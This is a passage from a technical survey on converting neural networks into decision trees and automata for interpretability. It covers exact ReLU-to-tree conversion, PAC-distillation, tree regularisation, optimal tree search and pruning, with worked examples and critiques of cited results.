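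Al-Tamari and Kadour write that the swing proves the system is stable because the angle stays within the failure limits. However, they give the swing as about ±0.5 radians and the limits as ±0.209, so at least one of these figures must be wrong. Even if the figures were correct, fifty successful simulations would not prove stability. A proof would require a mathematical analysis of the tree and the physics together, as Bastani and colleagues did for cart-pole.

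## Exact conversion into a tree, and when a small tree exists

The trees in the last three sections only approximate their teachers. A tree can reproduce many networks exactly if its leaves can hold linear functions instead of fixed outputs and its tests can use weighted sums of features. Such trees are usually too large or too complicated to read, so it also matters which networks have a small tree.

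### Turning each unit into a test

Many networks use rectified linear units, or ReLUs. If z is a unit's weighted sum, including the bias, a ReLU outputs z when it is positive and 0 otherwise:

ReLU(z) = max(z, 0).

The unit is on when z > 0 and off otherwise. An input's activation pattern is the set of units that are on for that input.

For inputs that share a pattern, each unit either passes on its weighted sum unchanged or outputs 0. A weighted sum of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum, so for these inputs the whole network reduces to one linear function of the features. In matrix form,

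f(x) = W_N A_{N−1} W_{N−1} ⋯ A₁ W₁ x,

where Wᵢ holds the weights of layer i, and Aᵢ is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for every unit that is on and a 0 for every unit that is off. (An extra input fixed at 1 carries the biases.) Once the pattern is known, every Aᵢ is known too, and the product is a single matrix.

A tree can therefore copy the network by testing each unit in turn and storing the right linear function at each leaf. Take a network with two hidden units:

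f = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂).

The tree has two levels of tests and four leaves.

| x₁ + x₂ > 0? | x₁ − x₂ > 0? | Function at the leaf |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 2x₂ |
| Yes | No | x₁ + x₂ |
| No | Yes | x₂ − x₁ |
| No | No | 0 |

For x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1, the network computes 4 − 2 = 2. Both tests give "yes", and the leaf computes 2 × 1 = 2.

Units in later layers work the same way, because after the earlier tests their inputs are linear functions of the features on each branch. Suppose a unit in a second layer is on when f > 1. Where f equals 2x₂, the tree tests whether 2x₂ > 1, and where f equals x₁ + x₂, it tests whether x₁ + x₂ > 1. The same unit therefore becomes a different test on each of these two branches. The other two branches need no test, because f can't exceed 1 there. It is 0 on one branch and x₂ − x₁ on the other, which is negative because the path has already established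 that x₁ − x₂ > 0.

### Patterns that cannot occur

With n hidden units, a tree that tests every unit on every path has 2ⁿ leaves, many of which may be unreachable. Adding ReLU(x₁) to the first layer of the example gives eight combinations of on and off units, but only six can occur. If x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ are both positive, their sum, 2x₁, is positive, so the new unit must be on. If neither is positive, 2x₁ cannot be positive, so the new unit must be off. The tree needs to test x₁ only on the two branches where exactly one of these expressions is positive, because x₁ can have either sign there.

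Geometry limits the number of patterns more generally. With two features, each first-layer unit divides the plane along a line, and each possible pattern corresponds to one of the resulting pieces. Twenty lines cut a plane into at most 211 pieces, so 20 units can produce at most 211 of the 1,048,576 combinations of on and off. The limit rises quickly with the number of features, reaching 616,666 patterns for 20 units with ten features.

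### EC-DT

Nguyen, Kasmarik and Abbass (2020), in *Towards Interpretable ANNs*, turned this idea into an algorithm called EC-DT, for "exact-convertible decision tree". It builds the full tree, converts each path into a rule, and deletes rules whose conditions contradict each other. (The printed pseudocode has the inequalities the wrong way round, so that a unit counts as off when its sum is positive.)

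Nguyen and colleagues tested EC-DT on 20 tasks, using networks with two hidden layers of five units. Ten units could have up to 1,024 activation patterns, but the average number of rules ranged from about 10 to 282 across tasks. EC-DT matched the networks on 100% of test inputs in every task. The table compares it with C5 (a successor to C4.5), a tree learner that they used to imitate the same networks with axis-aligned splits.

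| Task | Fidelity of C5 | C5: rules / conditions per rule | EC-DT: rules / conditions per rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin disease | 99.4% | 8.1 / 2.7 | 28.0 / 9.0 |
| Balance scale | 84.6% | 19.0 / 2.9 | 20.4 / 10.0 |
| Skin colour in photographs | 91.9% | 48.3 / 2.6 | 28.9 / 11.0 |
| Particle physics | 84.9% | 86.4 / 6.7 | 109.9 / 11.0 |
| Driving a flock of sheep | 92.7% | 1,098 / 5.3 | 282 / 9.0 |

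For skin disease, the ordinary tree is almost as faithful to the network as the exact tree and much simpler, so exact conversion has little benefit. For driving sheep, the exact tree has about a quarter as many rules as the ordinary one, but each rule contains nine weighted sums, so the number of leaves is a misleading measure of which tree is more readable.

In the skin-colour task, one C5 rule classifies a pixel as skin if its blue value is above 92, its green value at most 157 and its red value above 231. One EC-DT rule for the same class has 11 conditions, each combining all three colours. A typical condition is −0.03 × blue + 4.52 × green − 4.14 × red ≤ −36.45. Nguyen and colleagues suggest drawing the region that a rule covers instead of printing its conditions. This works when two features vary and the rest are fixed, as in their map of green and blue at a red value of 255, but a drawing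 cannot show a region in 20 dimensions.

EC-DT also slows down sharply as the network grows. It took 1.94 seconds to convert a network with 10 hidden units, 34 minutes for one with 20, and about 24 days for one with 30. Each additional ten units multiplied the time by roughly 1,000, as expected from an algorithm that lists all 2ⁿ patterns before discarding the impossible ones. Finding the rule for a single input took only 0.0035 seconds on average, because the network's activations give the pattern.

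This growth occurs partly because different branches share the same weights in the network, while the written-out tree repeats those weights for every branch. Jaakkola and Lee show in *Locally Constant Networks* that this sharing lets M neurons represent a multivariate tree with 2^M leaves.

### Other kinds of network

*Neural Networks are Decision Trees* (Aytekin, 2022) extends the equivalence to convolutional networks, which are common for images, and to networks with skip connections (links that bypass a layer) or normalization. The paper claims the equivalence for any activation function, but a finite tree can only approximate smooth ones such as tanh. With linear tests and linear leaves, such a tree computes only functions made of flat pieces, and tanh is curved everywhere except at a single point. The tree can approximate the curve with short straight segments, but each test then has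 more than two branches, and the tree grows very fast as segments are added.

Convolutional layers fit the scheme because a convolution is a weighted sum in which many weights are equal or zero. Max-pooling, which keeps the largest value in each small patch of an image, becomes a set of comparisons. Finding the largest of four values by comparing every pair takes six tests. A recurrent network needs a level of tests for every unit at every time step, so 50 units reading 100 symbols produce a tree with 5,000 levels. (Automata, which a later section covers, avoid this growth by reusing their states.)

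### Exact trees for controllers

Chang, Dahlin and colleagues (2023), in *Exact and Cost-Effective Automated Transformation of Neural Network Controllers*, avoid building branches that no input can reach. They convert ReLU networks that score each action and choose the one with the highest score. Before adding a test, the algorithm checks whether any input that reaches the node could pass it and whether any could fail it. Both checks are linear programs, which computers can solve efficiently. If only one outcome is possible, the algorithm skips the test. After the tests for hidden units, it adds tests that compare the scores of two actions, until one action is best for every input at the leaf.

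The trees that Chang and colleagues call soft decision trees behave like hard ones. Each test passes a weighted sum through a sigmoid and sends the input to the right branch if the result exceeds 0.5, which happens exactly when the weighted sum is positive.

They prove that the number of nodes is at most proportional to

2^k × ∏ₗ (wₗⁿ / n!),

where n is the number of input features, k the number of actions and wₗ the width of hidden layer l. For a fixed number of inputs, actions and layers, this is polynomial in the width. The exponent is the number of inputs, though. Doubling the width of one hidden layer multiplies the bound by 4 for a controller with two inputs and by 16 for one with four. For a network that reads images of 784 pixels, the factor is 2⁷⁸⁴.

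The researchers converted controllers for two standard tasks, driving an underpowered car up a hill (two inputs) and balancing a pole on a cart (four inputs). Each conversion took less than a minute. They kept the networks as controllers and used the trees to prove that the car reaches the top or the pole stays upright from a whole range of starting points. With a method that bounds the reachable states one or two steps at a time, verifying the tree instead of the network was up to 21 times faster for the car and up to twice as fast for the pole.

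Because each tree matches its network exactly, these proofs also apply to the networks, unlike Bastani and colleagues' proof about their Pong tree. Verification can still be hard after exact conversion. When the researchers tried to check all time steps at once for a car controller with a single hidden unit, the solver could handle at most 38 steps with the network and 64 with the tree within its limit of about 17 hours. For the pole, it could handle no more than 10 steps with either.

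A toy example in the paper also shows that an exact conversion need not produce the smallest tree. The network has one hidden unit and chooses action 3 if x₁ > 0.001 and action 1 otherwise. The converted tree first tests whether x₁ > 0, because the hidden unit switches on there, and then whether x₁ > 0.001. Two of its three leaves give action 1, so a tree with only the second test would behave identically.

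### RENTT, and why it ends in feature importance

*Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees* (Monke, Fresz and colleagues, 2025) introduces RENTT (Runtime Efficient Network to Tree Transformation), an algorithm that makes conversion practical for larger networks by building fewer branches. It runs the available data through the network, records the activation patterns that occur, and builds paths only for those. The tree therefore has no more leaves than there are examples, however many units the network has. The derivation covers convolutional and recurrent networks, but the published code handles only fully connected ones.

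In Monke and colleagues' timings, RENTT's running time grew roughly with the number of hidden units to the power of 1.3 to 1.5, and its memory use to the power of 1.7 to 1.9. Extending these trends to 10,000 hidden units gives 3 to 30 minutes and 31 to 630 GB of memory. They did not convert a network of that size, and their workstation had 96 GB. For EC-DT's running time, they fitted a power of about 19. This probably understates the difference for large networks, since EC-DT's running time doubled with each added unit in the earlier timings.

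The saving weakens the guarantee. RENTT's tree matches the network exactly on the data used to build it, but a new input may have a pattern that never occurred in those data. The tree has no path for such an input, and adding one requires the original network. Chang and colleagues instead remove only the patterns that no input can produce, which takes more time and memory.

Monke and colleagues acknowledge that the trees are too complex to understand directly, so they summarise them with two measures of feature importance. A feature's effect is its weight in the leaf's linear function, and its contribution is that weight multiplied by the feature's value. In the two-unit example, the input x₁ = 3, x₂ = 1 reaches the leaf with the function 2x₂. The effect and contribution are both 0 for x₁ and both 2 for x₂.

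These numbers are exact, but they leave out the tests on the path. In the example, the calculated effect of x₁ is 0, although x₁ helps determine which leaf the input reaches. If x₁ fell from 3 to 0, the input would move to the leaf with the function x₁ + x₂, and the output would drop from 2 to 1. Averages over the whole tree lose more information. For a network that computes |x| with one region on each side of zero, the effect of x is −1 on the left and 1 on the right. The global effect, the average over regions, is 0, even though x completely determines the output. The average also gives every region equal weight, regardless of how many examples it contains.

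Monke and colleagues judge other methods against RENTT's values, which they treat as the ground truth. On the four real classification datasets and two real regression datasets where they could compare all the local methods, LIME and SHAP (a method based on Shapley values) differed from RENTT by more than 150% of the values' typical size. LIME and SHAP were not necessarily wrong by that much. SHAP measures contributions relative to the network's average output, while RENTT measures them relative to the constant term of one leaf. On a simple linear function, these different baselines accounted for most of the disagreement between SHAP and RENTT.

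For some of the networks, the conversion produced a tree that reduced to a single linear function over all the data, so a much simpler model would have given the same outputs. A developer could learn this without reading the tree.

### A function that no small axis-aligned tree can imitate

The exact trees so far follow the network's structure. We can also ask how small a tree can be if only its outputs matter. For some functions, every accurate tree with ordinary one-feature tests is very large.

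The standard example is parity. Given d bits, the output is 1 if an odd number of them are on and 0 otherwise. If the path to a leaf tests fewer than d bits, flipping an untested bit changes the parity but not the leaf the input reaches. The inputs at that leaf therefore form pairs with opposite parities, and since the leaf gives both members of a pair the same output, it is wrong on exactly half of its inputs. A tree that is always right must test every bit on every path. Each leaf then receives exactly one input, so the tree needs 2^d leaves, or 1,048,576 for 20 bits.

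Allowing some errors hardly helps. Suppose a tree has s leaves, and k of them lie on paths that test all d bits. Those k leaves receive one input each and can be right every time. All the other leaves are right on exactly half of their inputs. The number of correct answers is therefore at most

k + (2^d − k)/2 = 2^(d−1) + k/2.

Since k is at most s, dividing by 2^d gives

fidelity ≤ 1/2 + s/2^(d+1).

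With 20 bits and 1,000 leaves, the limit is 50.05%. A tree with one leaf achieves 50%.

A network can compute the same function with very few units. Let S be the number of bits that are on. Twenty hidden units that compute ReLU(S), ReLU(S − 1), and so on up to ReLU(S − 19), with output weights 1, −2, 2, −2 and so on, produce a zigzag that is 0 when S is even and 1 when it is odd. For an input with three bits on, the output is 3 − 2×2 + 2×1 = 1. Exact conversion works very well here. The units switch on one after another as S increases, so only 21 activation patterns can occur, and the multivariate tree has 21 leaves. Its tests ask whether more than a certain number of bits are on, which is easy to understand. Whether a small tree exists therefore depends on which tests the tree may use as well as on the network. (The next section covers multivariate splits and searches for the best tree of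 a given size.)

The bound also assumes that all 2^d inputs are equally likely. If real inputs never have more than one bit on, a tree that checks the bits one at a time needs only 21 leaves to be right every time.

### PAC-distillation

Even when a small tree exists, an algorithm still has to find it. Boix-Adserà studies how much time and data this takes. The theory uses the error defined in the first section, the probability that surrogate and teacher disagree. A class of teachers F is (ε, δ)-distillable into a class of surrogates G, with n samples and t steps, if a single algorithm works for every teacher f in F and every input distribution D. The algorithm receives f and n random inputs from D, takes at most t steps, and outputs a surrogate g in G such that

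P[ error(g) ≤ ε ] ≥ 1 − δ.

The name PAC-distillation comes from PAC-learning, where PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". "Probably" refers to δ, and "approximately" to ε. In PAC-learning, the algorithm receives only the labels f(x₁), …, f(xₙ), not f itself.

Running the teacher network on chosen inputs can greatly reduce the work of learning its function. If the network reads d bits but its output depends on only k of them, learning the function from noisy examples is thought to take at least about d^k steps. With access to the network, an algorithm can start from two inputs with different outputs and, in one of them, change half of the bits in which they differ. The new input's output must differ from one of the original two, which halves the number of candidate bits. Among 100 bits, about seven such queries find one that matters. The total number of queries grows with k·log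 d + 2^k. For d = 100 and k = 5, d^k is ten billion, while k·log₂ d + 2^k is about 65.

Finding the smallest decision tree that fits a set of examples is NP-hard, so computer scientists do not expect any efficient algorithm to solve every case. The problem remains NP-hard if the algorithm can only query the network. When all inputs are equally likely, the best query algorithm that Boix-Adserà cites needs about d² × s^(O(log log s)) steps for a tree with s nodes. This grows more slowly than earlier bounds but faster than any polynomial in s.

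### Using the hidden units to find the tree

Boix-Adserà gets a polynomial running time by also using the network's hidden units. The method needs an assumption called the linear representation property. Let φ(x) be the vector of all the hidden units' activations for input x. Each path from the root of a tree to one of its nodes corresponds to an AND of conditions, such as "x₃ is on and x₇ is off". The property holds if, for every such path, there is a weight vector w, of length at most τ, for which

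w · φ(x) = 1 if x satisfies all the conditions on the path, and 0 otherwise.

In other words, a weighted sum of the hidden units shows whether an input would reach any given node of the tree.

The algorithm has two stages. The search stage starts with the empty path and extends it by one condition at a time. For each candidate AND of conditions, it fits a linear probe, a linear model that predicts from φ(x) whether the input satisfies the AND. It keeps the candidate if the probe's error is below a threshold, and extends only the candidates it has kept. The threshold has to become stricter with depth because an AND of k bits is true for only one in 2^k inputs, so a probe that always outputs 0 has a mean squared error of just 2^(−k). The algorithm sets the threshold at an eighth of that error.

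The search stays manageable because a network can represent only a limited number of ANDs in this way. Boix-Adserà proves that at most 2^(3k+4) × τ² × B² different ANDs of k bits can pass, where B is the maximum length of φ(x). This limit does not depend on the number of input bits.

In the second stage, the algorithm estimates how often the network outputs 1 and 0 on the inputs that satisfy each surviving AND. It then uses dynamic programming, which combines solutions to small subproblems, to build the tree of the desired size that agrees with the network most often.

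When all inputs are equally likely, the total time is polynomial in the number of input bits, the size of the tree, the number of hidden units, τ, B and 1/ε. For other distributions, the time also grows with 2^r, where r is the depth of the tree. The time is still polynomial in the size of the tree if the tree is reasonably balanced, but not if it has a few very long branches.

The experiments used random trees of depth 2 to 5 over 100 bits, five trees for each depth. Boix-Adserà trained a five-layer network on 100,000 examples from each tree, or a million for depth 5, then tried to recover the tree from the network. This version of the algorithm kept a set number of the best ANDs at each level instead of using a fixed error threshold.

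| Depth of the tree | ANDs kept per level | Inputs on which the recovered tree was right | Share of all possible ANDs tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10 | 74–88% | 0.01% |
| 4 | 200 | 100% | 0.15% |
| 5 | 10 | 69–81% | 0.0003% |
| 5 | 100 | 87–97% | 0.003% |
| 5 | 1,000 | 97–100% | 0.02% |

The method recovered the trees almost perfectly after testing a tiny share of the candidates, which supports the linear representation property for these networks. At depth 5 that share was 0.02%, which still meant about 540,000 probes per network. A more important limitation is that a small tree was certain to exist, because each network had learned from one. A network trained on medical records or photographs may have no small tree. Boix-Adserà notes that networks do learn functions with no small tree, and suggests that the same approach might extract other kinds of simple model.

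Boix-Adserà also proposes ranking types of model by what they can be converted into. If an efficient algorithm can turn every model in class F into an equivalent model in class G, F counts as at least as interpretable as G, since a reader can always run the conversion first. This makes sense when G consists of small trees. But the same rule also makes the controllers that Chang and colleagues converted, which have few inputs and layers, at least as interpretable as the multivariate trees they become. Those trees are hard to read, so this ranking doesn't show that the controllers are easy to interpret.

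### How many inputs distillation needs

Another of Boix-Adserà's theorems concerns data instead of running time. If F is perfectly distillable into G, meaning that some algorithm can achieve any ε and δ above zero, then

n = ⌈ln(1/δ)/ε⌉

random inputs are enough, provided the possible inputs can be listed one after another. To reach 99% fidelity with 95% probability, that is 300 inputs. The number does not depend on how large or complicated the models are. The proof has the algorithm choose a surrogate that matches the teacher on every input in the list up to the last one it has sampled. If the remaining inputs had a total probability above ε, n random draws would all miss them with a probability of at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is no more than δ.

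This result has limited use for small trees because it requires G to already contain surrogates that match the teacher as closely as desired. If the number of possible inputs is finite, this condition means that G contains the teacher's exact function, and the algorithm then needs no samples. For 20-bit parity and trees with 1,000 leaves, the condition fails, and no amount of data raises fidelity above 50.05%. The theorem also requires G to stay fixed, so it does not cover the common case in which higher fidelity requires a larger tree. It also gives no bound on how long the algorithm would take to find the surrogate.

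When no perfect surrogate exists, the natural goal is to get within ε of the best one in G, which Boix-Adserà calls agnostic distillation. This can take far more data. For a pair of classes constructed to be difficult, with 2²⁰ possible inputs, getting within one percentage point of the best surrogate 99% of the time takes at least 262,144 samples. Small trees need far fewer because there are relatively few of them. By a standard argument from learning theory, the number of samples needed for trees with s leaves over d bits grows at most in proportion to s·log(d)/ε². Halving ε quadruples this bound, while going from 100 bits to 10,000 only doubles it.

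## Getting more fidelity from a tree of limited size

When no small tree matches the network exactly, someone has to decide how much fidelity an extra leaf is worth. A common way to express this decision is to choose the tree that minimises

(1 − fidelity) + λ × (number of leaves),

where λ is the price of a leaf. *MurTree* (2020) traces this kind of penalty to the original 1984 work on CART. In an ordinary tree the first term counts errors against the true labels, and in a surrogate it counts disagreements with the teacher.

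Suppose the best trees with 8, 64 and 1,024 leaves have fidelities of 88%, 94% and 97%. (These figures are invented.) The table gives the cost of each tree at three values of λ.

| Leaves | Fidelity | λ = 0.002 | λ = 0.0005 | λ = 0.00001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 88% | **0.136** | 0.124 | 0.120 |
| 64 | 94% | 0.188 | **0.092** | 0.061 |
| 1,024 | 97% | 2.078 | 0.542 | **0.040** |

Going from 8 to 64 leaves reduces disagreement by 0.06 but adds 56 leaves, so it is worthwhile only if λ is below 0.06/56, or about 0.0011. Going from 64 to 1,024 leaves is worthwhile only if λ is below 0.03/960, or about 0.00003. Anyone who chooses the largest tree is therefore willing to read an extra leaf to correct the output for one input in 32,000.

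The penalty also rules out tests that few inputs reach. *Optimal Sparse Decision Trees* (2019) includes a proof that every test in the best tree must receive at least 2λ of the data. With two classes, a leaf can always match the teacher on at least half of its inputs, so splitting it corrects at most the other half, and the split must lower the overall error rate by at least λ to offset the penalty. If λ is 0.001, each test in the best tree receives at least one in 500 inputs.

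There are several ways to get more fidelity from the same number of leaves. Each has a cost that the leaf count leaves out.

### Better input features

An engineered feature, such as the distance between two points or pole urgency in the pole-balancing tree, lets one test replace many. TREPAN's m-of-n tests reduce the number of leaves in a similar way.

In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, Farooq and Iqbal (2026) measured the benefit on simulated drones. Five drones move around a 20-by-20 grid to capture three targets and send each other messages chosen from a set of 128. Farooq and Iqbal trained networks to control the drones, then fitted a CART tree of depth 15 to 100,000 recorded decisions for each drone.

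| Inputs to the tree | Fidelity |
|---|---|
| 14 raw observations | 78.2% |
| + spatial features, such as distances | 89.4% |
| + features of the messages | 94.7% |
| + task features, such as time remaining | 97.9% |

Some of this gain comes from extra information. The network receives messages that the raw observations leave out, so a tree given only those observations could not fully match it at any size. The tree also has information that the network lacks. The most common test in the trees, at 18% of the total, uses the distance to the nearest target. Farooq and Iqbal calculate this distance from the targets' actual positions, but a drone senses targets only within two cells. The network may infer a target's rough position from messages, but it is unlikely to compare the exact distance with a threshold.

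Engineered features also move complexity out of the tree and into definitions that the reader has to learn. "Communication degree", for example, is the number of other drones within eight cells. A few features contain part of the network. They describe how much weight the network gives to a neighbour's message, and Farooq and Iqbal obtained them by running that part of the network and storing its outputs in a table. Fewer than 3% of the tests use these features. But in the extreme case, a tree could use the network's own answer as its only feature, which would give it perfect fidelity but explain nothing.

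### Trees for people and trees for programs

The drone trees are far too large to read, with about 1,800 tests at depth 15 and 4,200 at depth 20. Fidelity was 91.2% at depth 10, 95.4% at depth 12, 97.9% at depth 15 and 98.3% at depth 20. Going from depth 15 to depth 20 adds 0.4 percentage points of fidelity and about 2,400 leaves, which is worthwhile only if λ, the penalty per leaf, is below about 0.0000017.

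Farooq and Iqbal suggest giving human auditors extracted subtrees of 8 to 15 nodes that lead to leaves where collisions are likely. Subtrees of that size are readable, but they cover only the situations someone thought to select.

The full trees are meant for PRISM, a program that calculates the probability of events in a system that moves between a finite number of states. Farooq and Iqbal used it to check the trees against 18 requirements, and the trees met 16, including all five safety requirements. These results are not proofs about the networks. They are not strict proofs about the trees either, because the PRISM model sometimes replaces a tree's action with a random one and estimates the behaviour of neighbouring drones from 1,000 recorded runs.

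Farooq and Iqbal therefore ran the original networks for 10,000 episodes and compared the results for six of the requirements.

| Event | Trees, calculated | Networks, simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Any collision | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Leaving the permitted area | 2.1% | 1.8% |
| Drones always keep the minimum distance | 97.2% | 97.8% |
| At least one target captured | 97.8% | 98.4% |
| All targets captured within 200 steps | 43.8% | 48.2% |
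| Coordinated capture | 82.4% | 86.1% |

The trees and the networks differ by at most 0.6 percentage points on the three safety figures, which come first in the table. All six differences are larger than Farooq and Iqbal's margins of error, so the two behave measurably differently.

Fidelity alone could not have established this. If the tree and the network disagree on 2.1% of steps and an episode has 200 steps, the worst-case bound on the network's collision probability is 0.3% plus 200 × 2.1%, or more than 400%, which is uninformative. In practice the safety figures were close because only 7% of the disagreements happened when another drone was within two cells. Most of the confidence in the networks' safety comes from the 10,000 simulated episodes, which are direct evidence that the networks rarely cause collisions, rather than from the trees.

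### A teacher that is easier to imitate

The design of the teacher can matter as much as the features. Farooq and Iqbal also trained two designs of drone that exchange vectors of 64 numbers instead of one of 128 fixed messages. Trees matched these networks 86.3% and 84.7% of the time, compared with 97.9% for fixed messages, although all three types of drone completed between 70% and 74% of their missions. Farooq and Iqbal had sorted the vectors into 128 groups to make them usable in PRISM, but trees that received the original numbers still had a fidelity of only 85.1%, so the sorting did not cause the gap.

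Wu, Hughes and colleagues (2017), in *Beyond Sparsity*, went further and made ease of imitation a goal of training. Their method, tree regularisation, trains a network to minimise

prediction error + λ × Ω(W),

where W stands for all the network's weights. To compute Ω(W), they run the network on the training inputs, fit a decision tree to its outputs, and take the average number of tests that an input passes through. This is the tree's average path length. Wu and colleagues chose it over the number of nodes because a good tree may have short paths for most inputs and a few long ones for unusual cases.

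Gradient descent cannot minimise Ω directly, for the same reason that it cannot train yes-or-no tests. A slight change in the weights usually leaves the tree unchanged. Wu and colleagues therefore train a second, much smaller network that takes the weights W as its input and estimates the path length. They train it on examples that pair weights with their true path lengths, taken from recent stages of training and from randomly chosen weights. The estimate changes smoothly with W, so gradient descent can reduce it along with the prediction error.

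They tested the method mainly on recurrent networks, using records of patients with sepsis or HIV and recordings of speech. Among networks that short trees could imitate, those trained with the new penalty predicted better than those trained with standard penalties on the size of the weights. For sepsis, AUC was 0.05 to 0.1 higher at path lengths of 2 to 10. Training the small network lengthened an epoch (one pass through the data) from 2,116 seconds to 3,977, but this was necessary only once every 25 epochs, so the average epoch took only 2,191 seconds.

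The trees agreed with their networks on 81% to 93% of test examples. Wu and colleagues report no comparable scores for networks trained in the usual way, so it is unclear how much the penalty improved fidelity. The scores also aren't adjusted for how often each network makes its most common prediction. The tree for deaths among HIV patients scored 93%, but if the network predicts survival for nearly everyone, a one-leaf tree that always predicts survival could score about as well.

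A sepsis specialist found the tree for mechanical ventilation sensible because it tested measures of breathing. The tree for deaths in hospital oddly gave some young patients without organ failure a high risk and some with organ failure a low one, which led to hypotheses about variables missing from the data. But fidelity was lowest for deaths in hospital, at 81% in a smaller network, so the odd branches may be errors in the tree rather than something the network learned.

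The main drawback of tree regularisation is that it changes the teacher, so it cannot explain a network that a hospital already uses. It can only produce a new one that is easier to explain. Wu, Parbhoo and colleagues defend this approach in *Optimizing for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks with Tree Regularization* (2019) on the grounds that ordinary training does not favour simple networks, and that many different networks are about equally accurate. They acknowledge that on some tasks a strong penalty greatly increases the error. For these tasks, they divide the inputs into regions that experts already recognise, such as surgical and non-surgical patients. They then train the network to resemble a small tree in each region, which gives the reader several trees to learn instead of one.

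### Searching for the best tree

Greedy learners such as CART can use more leaves than they need. Van der Linden, Vos and colleagues (2024) note in *Optimal or Greedy Decision Trees?* that a greedy tree can in theory be arbitrarily larger than the best one. The alternative is to search through whole trees.

The search works because the best tree of depth d consists of a root test and the best trees of depth d − 1 for the two groups of inputs that the test creates. A solver can try every root test, solve the two smaller problems separately, and store the answers in case the same group comes up again. It can also rule out many splits without trying them. Any tree with a test has at least two leaves, so its objective value is at least 2λ. If a single leaf disagrees with the teacher on at most a fraction λ of the inputs, its objective value is at most 2λ, so no split can improve on it.

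van der Linden and colleagues compared this kind of search with CART on 109 datasets and found that the optimal trees were smaller and more accurate on average. More data did not close the gap in their experiments. With a depth limit, CART failed to find the best tree even as the data grew. Without one, it caught up in accuracy, but its trees never became as small. This fits the earlier point that more queries to the teacher do not make up for a greedy choice of tests.

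Search can also optimise the agreement rate directly. Greedy learners need a substitute such as Gini impurity, because they perform worse when they choose each test by accuracy.

The gains are usually modest. *Near-Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second* (Babbar, McTavish and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier comparisons in which optimal trees were 1 to 2 percentage points more accurate on average, and as much as 10 points more accurate on some datasets. All these experiments used true labels. If the solvers imitated a teacher, the gain in fidelity could be larger or smaller than the gain in accuracy.

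The computing time of a full search grows, in the worst case, with the number of features raised to the power of the depth. SPLIT, proposed by Babbar and colleagues, searches fully only near the root and at first assumes greedy choices below. This assumption does little harm because a subtree with only a few tests left leaves little room for bad choices. For trees of depth five with a full search of the top two levels, the time grows with the cube of the number of features instead of the fifth power. On a dataset of bicycle rentals, SPLIT took about 10 seconds and the full search about 1,000.

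Most of these solvers accept only yes-or-no features, so someone has to choose the possible thresholds in advance, and the tree is optimal only among trees that use those thresholds. Many other trees may also be nearly as good. Babbar and colleagues found at least 370 trees for the bicycle data whose penalised error was within 0.01 of the minimum.

Researchers can also search for a small controller without a teacher. *In Search of Trees* (2024) describes a method that finds the best small tree for controlling a system by running candidate trees on it. The search time grows exponentially with the size of the tree and the number of possible tests, and some systems have no small tree that can control them. A tree found this way may replace a network, but it doesn't explain how the network works because it wasn't derived from it.

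Letting branches merge, which turns the tree into a decision diagram, can reduce its size more than any search for a smaller tree. A tree that computes the parity of 20 bits needs over a million leaves. In a diagram, all branches with the same parity so far can merge after each bit, so it needs only 39 tests, one for the first bit and two for each of the others.

### Pruning a tree that is too large

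The last option is to grow a large tree and remove the parts that contribute least. In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, Ringer and Tokic (2026) fitted trees with up to 1,024 leaves to the actions of neural-network control policies, then compared three ways of cutting the trees back. Two were simple rules, one that limited the depth and one that stopped splitting a node when nearly all its inputs had the same action.

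The third, which performed best in most environments, repeats the following steps:

1. Run the tree and count how often it visits each node.
2. Remove a batch of the least visited nodes.
3. Run the smaller tree and measure its return.
4. Keep the change if the return has not dropped too far since the previous step and is still above a fixed minimum. Otherwise, split the batch in half and try each half separately.

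The third and fourth steps protect nodes that are rarely used but necessary, such as those that prevent a crash. After each round, the method merges neighbouring leaves with the same action, which makes the tree smaller without changing its behaviour.

On a pole-balancing task, pruning reduced an eight-leaf tree to six leaves without reducing performance. The table shows selected steps for a spacecraft-landing task, where the network's own return was 262.

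| Leaves | Average return |
|---|---|
| 1,024 | 236.5 ± 95.5 |
| 654 | 219.0 ± 125.5 |
| 126 | 163.5 ± 149.8 |
| 32 | 206.4 ± 91.0 |
| 29 | 185.3 ± 130.5 |

The 32-leaf tree had 3% of the original tree's leaves and kept 87% of its return. It also did better than the 126-leaf tree, so stopping at the first large drop would have left a larger and worse tree. The returns vary so much that part of this advantage may be luck.

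Pruning cannot fix a tree that already performs poorly. For a simulated walking robot, the unpruned tree's return was 1,815, compared with 3,917 for the network. The method also requires a lot of computation, because every proposed cut requires new episodes. Ringer and Tokic did not test whether people understood the pruned trees better.

A more serious problem for explanation is that the method preserves the return rather than fidelity, so a pruned tree can keep its return while choosing different actions from the network. The same is true of *dtControl2+ε* (2026), a tool that writes controllers as decision trees and can give up some performance to make them smaller. In its experiments, allowing this loss always made the tree smaller. Someone who wants to explain the network could instead accept a cut only if the agreement rate stays high. This would also take less computation, because it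 requires only a set of recorded states and the network's actions in them.

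## Automata built by grouping a recurrent network's hidden states

The trees in the previous sections imitate networks that take a fixed number of features, whereas a recurrent network reads a sequence of any length. If the hidden states it visits fall into a few groups, each group can become one state of a finite automaton.

The network computes each hidden state from the previous one and the current symbol:

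hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, xₜ).

In the simplest design, f is a layer of ordinary units with a function such as tanh, which turns any number into one between −1 and 1. A second-order network instead uses products of hidden units and input units, so each symbol has its own weights. A second-order network with a single hidden unit can track whether it has read an even number of ones. It starts at h = 1 and updates h as follows:

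- after a 0, the new h is tanh(2h);
- after a 1, the new h is tanh(−2h).

The network accepts a sequence if h ends above zero. On the sequence 1, 0, 1, 1, h starts at 1 and becomes −0.964, −0.959, 0.958 and finally −0.958, so the network rejects the sequence.

The hidden state could take infinitely many values, but it stays close to 0.96 or −0.96 because each update shrinks small differences there. A difference of 0.01 falls below 0.002 in one step. With weights of ±0.9 instead of ±2, h would still have the right sign in exact arithmetic, but after 100 symbols it would be within 0.00003 of zero, where very small noise could flip its sign. In *The Dynamics of Discrete-Time Computation, with Application to Recurrent Neural Networks* (1996), Casey proved that a network that robustly performs a finite-state computation must organise its hidden states like the states of the smallest automaton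 for that computation. The result does not apply to the network with weights of ±0.9, because that network is not robust to noise.

### From hidden states to an automaton

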